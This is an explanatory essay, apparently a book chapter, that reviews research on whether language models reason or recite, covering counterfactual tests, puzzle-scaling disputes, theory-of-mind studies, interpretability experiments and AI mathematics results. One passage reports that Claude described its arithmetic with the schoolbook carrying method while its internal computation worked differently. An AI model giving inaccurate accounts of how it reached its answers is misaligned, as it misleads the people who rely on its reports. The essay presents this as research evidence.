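*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on two-digit addition in several bases, with 1,000 sums in each. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100, whereas in base 10 it would be 89. GPT-4 got 100% of the sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When asked to think step by step, it got 98.2% and 38.6%.

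They also checked whether GPT-4 had understood the instruction by asking it which number comes after a given one. It answered 90% of these questions correctly in base 9, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of the fall. Addition was one of 11 tasks. The table shows how GPT-4 did on six of them when asked to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
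|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Placing objects on a map | Map rotated by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
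| Drawing objects with code | Upside down | 86% | 51% | 99% |

The chess result is the most striking. GPT-4 always correctly identified the new positions of the knights and bishops, but it judged the openings little better than chance.

GPT-4's unicorn drawing in the "sparks" paper left it unclear whether the model had something like a picture of the whole animal or had only learned which shapes usually go where. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for upside-down drawings, it often left the object upright or drew it badly, and the unicorn was among the objects it struggled with. This favours the second explanation, at least for that model.

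GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Base 9 is much closer to base 10 than base 16 is, so familiarity evidently mattered more than similarity. But reciting can't fully explain GPT-4's performance, because 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88% without changing its weights. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also found that models that did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the altered ones.

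They admitted that they could not make the versions exactly equal in difficulty. For instance, base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average. Those extra digits could hardly account for a fall of 60 points, but unequal difficulty might matter more in a music test that asked for a note of a famous melody in an unusual key. A musician might need the extra step of recalling the note in the usual key and then converting it.

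*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that changing the base tests only whether a model can follow a new rule, whereas a full counterfactual question also requires the solver to infer something hidden. Suppose three pens at £2 each and a gift of unknown price cost £11 in total. To find what the bill would have been with five pens, the solver must first infer that the gift cost £5, then calculate the new total of £15. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a changed condition and 68.6% when it also had to infer something hidden. The extra step probably explains some of that gap. But the 93.1% score suggests that changing a condition in an ordinary problem no longer gave a good model much trouble.

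All these results are now out of date. A model that can earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly add in base 9. It may still do relatively worse under unfamiliar rules, but researchers would need harder tasks to find out, because near-perfect scores on both the familiar and unfamiliar versions would hide any difference.

### Likely and unlikely answers

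Wu and colleagues looked for gaps across a wide range of tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted where the gaps would be. Because a network trained to predict text learns which texts are likely, they expected it to do better when the correct answer was likely text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. This design largely avoids the problem of unequal difficulty, because the steps are the same whatever the words are.

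GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of a task. One such task was decoding a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when the shift was 13. With the same sentence and a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who miscounted letters would have produced gibberish, but GPT-4's wrong answer was fluent English, as one would expect if it was favoring a likely sentence over the one the cipher encoded.

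Something similar happened in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the calculation that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a calculation with no special use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and found that the disadvantage on rare tasks had almost vanished. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But when they made a sorting task harder by choosing only words that began with "i", the model was substantially better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse, a difference the easier tests had hidden.

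The effect of likely answers was more persistent. On the ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's gap. Reasoning in steps doesn't automatically remove the effect, because the model also generates the steps as text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had already tested prompting models to convert each letter to a number, do the arithmetic and convert the result back to a letter. Such prompting improved accuracy on shift ciphers but left it far from perfect.

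These experiments are good evidence that training on text affects how a model solves problems, but poor evidence that the model has no general method, because a model that only produced likely sentences could not have decoded almost half of the unlikely ones.

### New names and numbers in school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a much smaller change. They took 100 of GSM8K's word problems and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the new versions and suggested that LLMs do not genuinely reason.

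Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the original models. The 5,000 questions in the new set are not independent tests, because a question that is hard for a model will probably be hard in all 50 variants. The score on the original versions also depends on only 100 answers, so a few lucky ones can raise it by several points. After allowing for both problems, Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models.

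They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the Apple team had claimed. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight remaining models. In five of the eight, the effect was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked the model to write a short program. Different models also seemed to fail for different reasons, such as losing track of which quantity belonged to which object or making arithmetic mistakes.

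The reanalysis undermines the sweeping conclusion, but a lack of statistical significance doesn't prove there was no effect. Small falls in the same direction across many models would be some evidence of a real one. The reanalysis also can't show whether the weakness has since shrunk, because it used the original study's models, many of which are small by today's standards.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made larger changes. In one version of the test, they added one or two conditions to each question. *Reason from Future* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct was less accurate on these questions, but the drop is hard to interpret because extra conditions make a problem harder for everyone.

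Another version added an irrelevant remark, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. In the best-known example, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. This is a more serious failure than a slip in arithmetic, because the model has done the wrong calculation. But schoolchildren may make the same mistake, since they learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason. Nobody can say how unusual the mistake is without testing some of them on the same questions.

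### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Some of the same Apple researchers later changed the size of a problem instead of its wording. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose rules stay the same at any size. Newspapers covered the paper, and critics of LLMs took it as conclusive evidence that reasoning models do not really reason.

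The most discussed puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, the game of disks and rods that GPT-4 had failed to solve. The same method works for any number of disks. To move ten disks, a player moves the top nine to the spare rod, moves the largest to the target rod, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

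Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at around seven or eight disks, and their accuracy dropped to nearly zero beyond a point that varied by model. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of room left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be "encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

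#### Small errors over many moves

A sudden collapse is what one would expect even if the model made mistakes at a low, constant rate. If every move has the same chance of being right and one mistake ruins the solution, the p^L formula gives these chances of a flawless run:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
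| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A person who makes one mistake in a thousand moves has mastered the puzzle by any ordinary standard, but would still fail the ten-disk version almost two times out of three. A score can therefore collapse even when the solver understands the method well.

However, a constant error rate doesn't explain all of the results. If the rate were constant, the first mistake should come, on average, after about the same number of moves in any long puzzle, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. The Apple team also tested DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off, so that it always chose the most probable next token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles. Random slips in choosing tokens were therefore not the main cause of the failures.

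#### Limits on output

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to Claude Opus. He argued that models failed because the answers were too long. In someone else's attempt to repeat the experiment, a model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." An automatic grader would count this as a failure to solve the puzzle.

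The token-limit argument works for the largest puzzles. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, while the Apple team allowed 64,000. The team later removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from a revised version of the paper. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens for the final list of moves. Lawsen first put the limit at around seven disks by assuming that a model had to write out the whole list at every step. He withdrew this assumption after readers pointed out that models didn't do this, and argued instead that models stopped early because they misjudged their own limits.

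This may explain why the models wrote less reasoning about bigger puzzles, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first error typically came at around the 40th of 255 moves. Stopping early to save space would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't cause an illegal move near the beginning.

Later experiments also suggest that output limits are not the main cause of the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the puzzle, and none of their answers were cut off. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did even worse, often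 making legal moves back and forth without finishing.

#### Impossible river crossings

In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested six or more pairs with a boat for three people. Lawsen pointed out that this version has no solution, so every model had to fail. The Apple team then restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, but maintained that their main finding held because models mostly failed even the three-pair version, which takes 11 moves.

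Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model had little trouble when the boat held two, as it did in the Apple team's three-pair puzzle, so the failure on that puzzle was specific to particular models. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three.

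The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so nobody is separated from their partner. This takes 197 crossings. A model with 99% accuracy per crossing would succeed only 14% of the time, so Gemini's accuracy must have been well above 99%. It could evidently keep up a simple routine for almost 200 moves. With four or five pairs and a boat that holds three people, no such routine works, and the solver has to search for a sequence that splits the pairs safely. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

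#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They mostly got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. He ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Still, most programmers asked to list 32,767 moves would also write a program, and it would be odd to count that against them.

The Apple team objected that models have probably seen programs for these puzzles many times. The objection is reasonable, because writing a program for the Towers of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. The experiment was meant to test whether a model could extend a method beyond the cases it had seen, and asking for a program makes the task familiar again. A better test would ask for a program that solves a puzzle with a newly invented rule.

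*The Illusion of Thinking* holds up only as a narrower claim than its title suggests. Several reasoning models of 2025 could explain a simple procedure but could not carry it out in text for a few hundred steps, even when they had enough room. This limits their reliability on any long task done without software to check it, but it doesn't establish a fundamental barrier. The newest models in the replies to the paper date from the first half of 2025, and Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 a year later suggests that a model with good notes can keep track of a changing situation through a long series of moves.

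### Theory of mind: a false failure and a false success

In the "sparks" paper, GPT-4 solved the theory-of-mind puzzle about the cat. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such puzzles could make a model fail. In one standard story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model gave the same answer, because it had matched the story to a familiar type and ignored the change.

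Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, built controls of this sort into his own tests. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) used 40 tasks with eight scenarios each. The character had a false belief in some scenarios and a true one in others, and a model had to get all eight right to pass a task. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies, while GPT-3.5 passed 20%. If its mistakes were independent, GPT-4 got about 96% of the scenarios right. A model that always answered "chocolate" would have passed none of the tasks. Ullman's criticism was therefore correct about GPT-3.5, but much less so about GPT-4.

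In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on the same kinds of test. GPT-4 matched or beat the people at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did badly on faux pas. In one story, a visitor tells a friend that her curtains are horrible, not knowing they are new. GPT-4 recognised that the remark was hurtful, but would not say whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, because this wasn't explicit in the story. The smaller model LLaMA2 beat the human participants on the faux pas test.

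The researchers then changed the question to ask whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 did well. It had been able to draw the inference on the original test but had held back from a definite answer. They also wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, and LLaMA2's advantage disappeared, because it was biased toward saying that people didn't know, whatever the story implied.

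A shortcut is harder to detect when the answers are good. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (*PNAS*, 2025), Edoardo Loru and colleagues asked six models to rate the reliability of news sites, and the ratings agreed well with those of professional rating organisations. The researchers also had models and non-expert volunteers follow the same procedure, in which they chose criteria, looked at a site's content and justified a rating. The models' criteria differed consistently from the volunteers', and the models appeared to rely more on associations between words and reliability, and on what they had already learned about the sites.

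Agreement with the experts therefore can't show that a model evaluates evidence as they do. The criteria a model gives may not be the ones that determine its rating, which is also true of people. Altering the material would be a more direct test. If researchers rewrote false articles in the sober style of a good newspaper, a model that relied on style would rate them higher, while one that checked the claims would not.

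### What a fair comparison with people needs

Strachan and colleagues could interpret their results because they had human controls. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the Apple team tested people on their altered problems. Wu and colleagues hypothesized, plausibly, that people might also do worse in base 9 under time pressure but would manage if they had long enough to think and revise.

The right comparison is between GPT-4's drop in score and the drop among human adults. GPT-4's accuracy in addition fell by about 60 points, from 98% in base 10 to 39% in base 9. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adults given ten seconds per sum scored 95% in base 10 and 60% in base 9. Their score would have dropped by 35 points, so only about 25 points of GPT-4's drop would need an explanation specific to GPT-4. If adults given five minutes scored 99% and 95%, almost all of GPT-4's drop would need one. The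 result depends heavily on the time limit, and there is no obvious way to convert minutes of human thought into tokens. Researchers can at least report results for several time limits and token budgets.

Giving people and models equal instructions is also harder than it sounds. People in an experiment usually get an explanation, a practice round and a chance to ask questions. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 no worked examples in their main test, and adding 16 closed most of the gap in base 9. In the faux pas test, people and GPT-4 faced the same question but were not equally willing to guess.

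Differences in tools can also make comparisons between people and models unfair. Someone playing the Towers of Hanoi with wooden disks can see where every disk is, while a model that lists all its moves in one answer has to work out the positions from its own text. A fair comparison would either have the person dictate all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle without seeing or touching the disks, or have software tell the model the position after every move. If the model can run code, the person should have a computer too.

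## What researchers find inside the models

Changing a problem can show that a model's method is fragile, but a model that still solves it could be using any of several methods. Both sides therefore make claims about what happens inside the network. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, argue that language models rely mainly on which words tend to occur together, and so fail to form consistent internal representations of what a text describes. Others, such as Agüera y Arcas, think that predicting text well requires knowledge of the world it describes. Developers can record every number in a network as it runs, but the numbers are hard to interpret because there are billions of them and nobody assigned them meanings.

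### Probes and interventions

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read a property from these numbers. They record the activations in thousands of cases where they already know the property, train the probe on most of the cases and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test cases, the activations contain information about the property.

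But the model may not use the information a probe finds. A passenger can read a car's speed from the speedometer, but bending the needle doesn't slow the car down. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations while it is running and check whether its output changes as they predicted. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, just as a drug trial is stronger evidence than finding that people who take a drug feel better. A crude change may disturb other things in the model too, so the result can still mislead. Researchers can check for this by making equally large changes that should not have the predicted effect.

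### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares some distance from the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network from scratch on 20 million games of Othello, solely to predict the next move. Each game was a list of squares in the order they were played, and the moves were legal but otherwise random. The network was not given the rules or a picture of the board. The squares were represented by 60 arbitrary tokens, which did not indicate which squares were neighbours.

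After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To find out whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game opening on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network with random weights, so its low error rate depended largely on what the trained network had learned.

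Li and colleagues left the list of moves unchanged and adjusted the network's activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so a network that used this information should now predict the moves for the edited board. Judged by the edited board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes before the intervention and 0.12 after it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from examples, because there were none.

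This experiment is the main source of the claim that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of the world. Its result is very hard to explain if the network knew only which moves tend to follow which. Later work has supported the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe does work if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

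### Planetary orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation.

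Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect even for systems it had not seen. But when they trained it further on a small sample of the true forces, it predicted the rest badly. They used software to search for a formula that matched its force predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and didn't include distance. A simple algorithm that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

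The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because this kind of software returns a formula however bad the predictions are. The bad predictions are good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse. But the training did little to require this, because Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another. Every simulated orbit was therefore an exact ellipse, which a network could continue without calculating forces. An Othello network, by contrast, can't identify legal moves without representing much of the board.

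The same researchers' results on Othello fit this explanation. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 labelled positions, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different orders of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than one without that training. It was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. It had apparently kept the parts of the board that mattered for its original task. Earlier training on Othello still helped when the new task was to judge which colour had more discs, raising accuracy from 75% to 96%.

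*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the orbit network's failure unclear and examines a possible cause in the network's inductive biases, the tendencies that determine what it learns from limited data. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The failure is therefore evidence about an ordinary transformer trained this way, not about neural networks in general.

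Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Because the masses stay the same within one solar system, the force is a constant divided by the squared distance, and one known value is enough to find the constant. Most of the models' force predictions were poor. All three models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and having to write out all 450 answers may have encouraged shortcuts.

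### What "world model" means

Li and colleagues used "world model" to mean an understandable internal model of the process that produces the sequences. In their experiment, the "world" was the current board position, and the evidence was that information about this position affected the network's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues defined a world model as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. In Othello, the inputs are lists of moves and the states are boards. By their test, a network has learned the world model if it relies on those states when it learns a new task from a few examples. It should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board, and usually differently if they don't. The test is about how the network learns new tasks, whereas Li and colleagues' claim is about what it uses for a task it has already learned.

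*From Kepler to Newton* sets a different standard by requiring a causal abstraction, which captures why something happens as well as what happens next. The comment in *Nature* declaring that human-level intelligence had already arrived used a looser definition, which a model can meet through its behaviour alone.

An Othello network can therefore have a world model in Li and colleagues' sense and largely lack one in Vafa and colleagues' sense. Similarly, a commuter's mental map may be good enough to choose every turn on the way to work but not to tell which of two stations is further north.

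### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Li and colleagues built their own network to study, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes, replaces some parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to imitate them. The researchers can then trace how one internal feature influences another as the model produces an answer. Because the replacement is only an approximation, they check their conclusions by intervening in the original model.

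In one experiment, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. Bubeck had blamed GPT-4's poor planning on the fact that it produces one word at a time. Claude also produced one word at a time, but it planned this line by choosing the last word in advance and writing toward it, though the plan covered only a single line of verse.

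Claude's explanation of its own arithmetic did not match what the researchers found inside the model. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths in parallel. One estimated the approximate sum, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

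Claude presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned separately how to add. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer. This applies to some early demonstrations, such as the biology answer that GPT-4 justified with a string of correct reasons.

Claude does more than look up stored sums when it adds, but its method may not be as general as carrying. A path that has learned the final digits of base-10 sums will often give the wrong digit in base 9. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-4 added in a similar way, but if it did, that would help explain why its accuracy fell so sharply when Wu and colleagues changed the base.

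### Concepts on the way to an answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for activations that a model could turn into words, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how much a tiny change in the activations at a given layer would raise the chance of the model producing that word, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts so that it reflected a general disposition and not the details of one text. This gives a pattern of activation for each word, which researchers can look for while the model is working or swap for another word's pattern. The tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

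The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answered 8. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but the pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated step like this, swapping the pattern produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

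The model seems to have identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the animal swap had changed the answer directly, because the pattern for "spider" already contains some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

The tool also gave new evidence of planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The pattern for "fight" was already present at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "light" at every position in the text, the ending became "morning light", with the word before the rhyme also changing to fit.

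#### A limited workspace

These patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer, and many tasks don't depend on them. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have found the "Spanish" pattern in both tasks, and only the swap revealed that the model used it only in the first.

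Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each point in the text. Even at the heaviest setting, this hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, probably because the text could hold the intermediate results. This may partly explain why reasoning models do better when they write long solutions.

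Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which the brain runs many specialised processes at once and shares a small selection of information among them. People can report this information and reason with it. The researchers claim that the patterns play a similar role in language models, but they acknowledge that the theory's separate processors have no obvious counterpart in a transformer. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

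#### Outside responses

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them with the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the modern form of global workspace theory. They called the finding a landmark in consciousness research and compared Claude's false account of how it does addition to human introspection, since people often invent explanations for what they have done.

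Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing for the non-profit Eleos AI Research, accepted that some representations are available for both reasoning and report, but were not convinced that these form a single workspace. The Jacobian lens selects patterns for their influence on what the model will write, so the patterns might share that influence but otherwise work through separate mechanisms.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public, and found the same main effects. But on some of his questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. This could happen if the model's representations of "France" and "Paris" shared a general element of Frenchness and the model never reasoned from one to the other. Nanda thought this unlikely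 as a general explanation, partly because it doesn't explain the rhymes. He was persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but took no position on the comparison with the brain.

Anthropic chose these commentators and has a commercial interest in impressive findings about Claude, so the replication on another company's model is more valuable than their praise. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the method and reproduces a small example on an open model, says that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

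### From one task to general intelligence

The Othello network refutes the claim that training on sequences can teach only surface patterns, and the spider experiment makes that claim very hard to defend for commercial LLMs. But the Othello network can only predict Othello moves, even though it has a detailed internal model of the game. General intelligence requires a wide range of abilities, so evidence of a sophisticated mechanism in one task can't establish it.

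The most relevant experiment tested whether one internal concept could serve many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model about the capital, language and continent of France, and each time made the same swap of its internal concept of France for that of China. The model answered every question as if it had been about China. If it had stored a separate response to each question, we would not expect the same swap to change all the answers appropriately.

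Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, a swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The failures are hard to interpret, because the model may handle small numbers differently or the tool may not capture its concepts of them. The successes are evidence of a reusable mechanism, which a general intelligence would need, but they come from simple questions about familiar facts.

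Similarly, Claude's use of shortcuts, such as its odd way of adding, doesn't prove that it lacks general intelligence, just as relying on rules of thumb doesn't prove that a person lacks it. Even a perfect workspace wouldn't supply every ability Claude is missing. Dehaene and Naccache note, for example, that it has no lasting memory of past conversations.

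## New results in mathematics and science

An open problem is one that nobody has solved, so its solution can't be in the training data. If a model solves one, that is strong evidence that it didn't just recall the answer. It is better evidence than a good score on a private test, because a developer may have trained the model on similar questions.

The solution alone doesn't show who chose the approach, how many attempts the model made or what they cost. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on one attempt in 1,000, and a computer can check each attempt. The model then has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof in 5,000 attempts, although almost all of them fail. The model may also have combined other people's published methods, which some critics regard as a lesser achievement.

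### From FrontierMath to Erdős's problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of them private. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of the problems across all levels and revised the benchmark. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

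The two scores therefore come from different sets of questions, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the rest. A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. Somebody also already knew the answer to each problem, and the benchmark asks only for a final answer that a program can check, so a model may reach the right number without being able to prove it.

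Open problems avoid that last difficulty only if nobody has already solved them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists hundreds of problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that the site listed as open. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. This was useful, but it was evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than of new mathematics.

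Reports of individual successes also leave out the failures, so they give no success rate. Epoch has tested models on Erdős problems with a fixed budget, which at least prevents a developer from getting a success through unlimited attempts.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning the solution breaks down after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had shown that this can happen in a version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

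According to Scientific American, the agents used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made the Euler equations blow up. These equations describe a fluid without friction, and mathematicians widely saw them as a step toward Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that AI agents can carry a hard argument further than people had, but weaker evidence that they can find a promising approach themselves.

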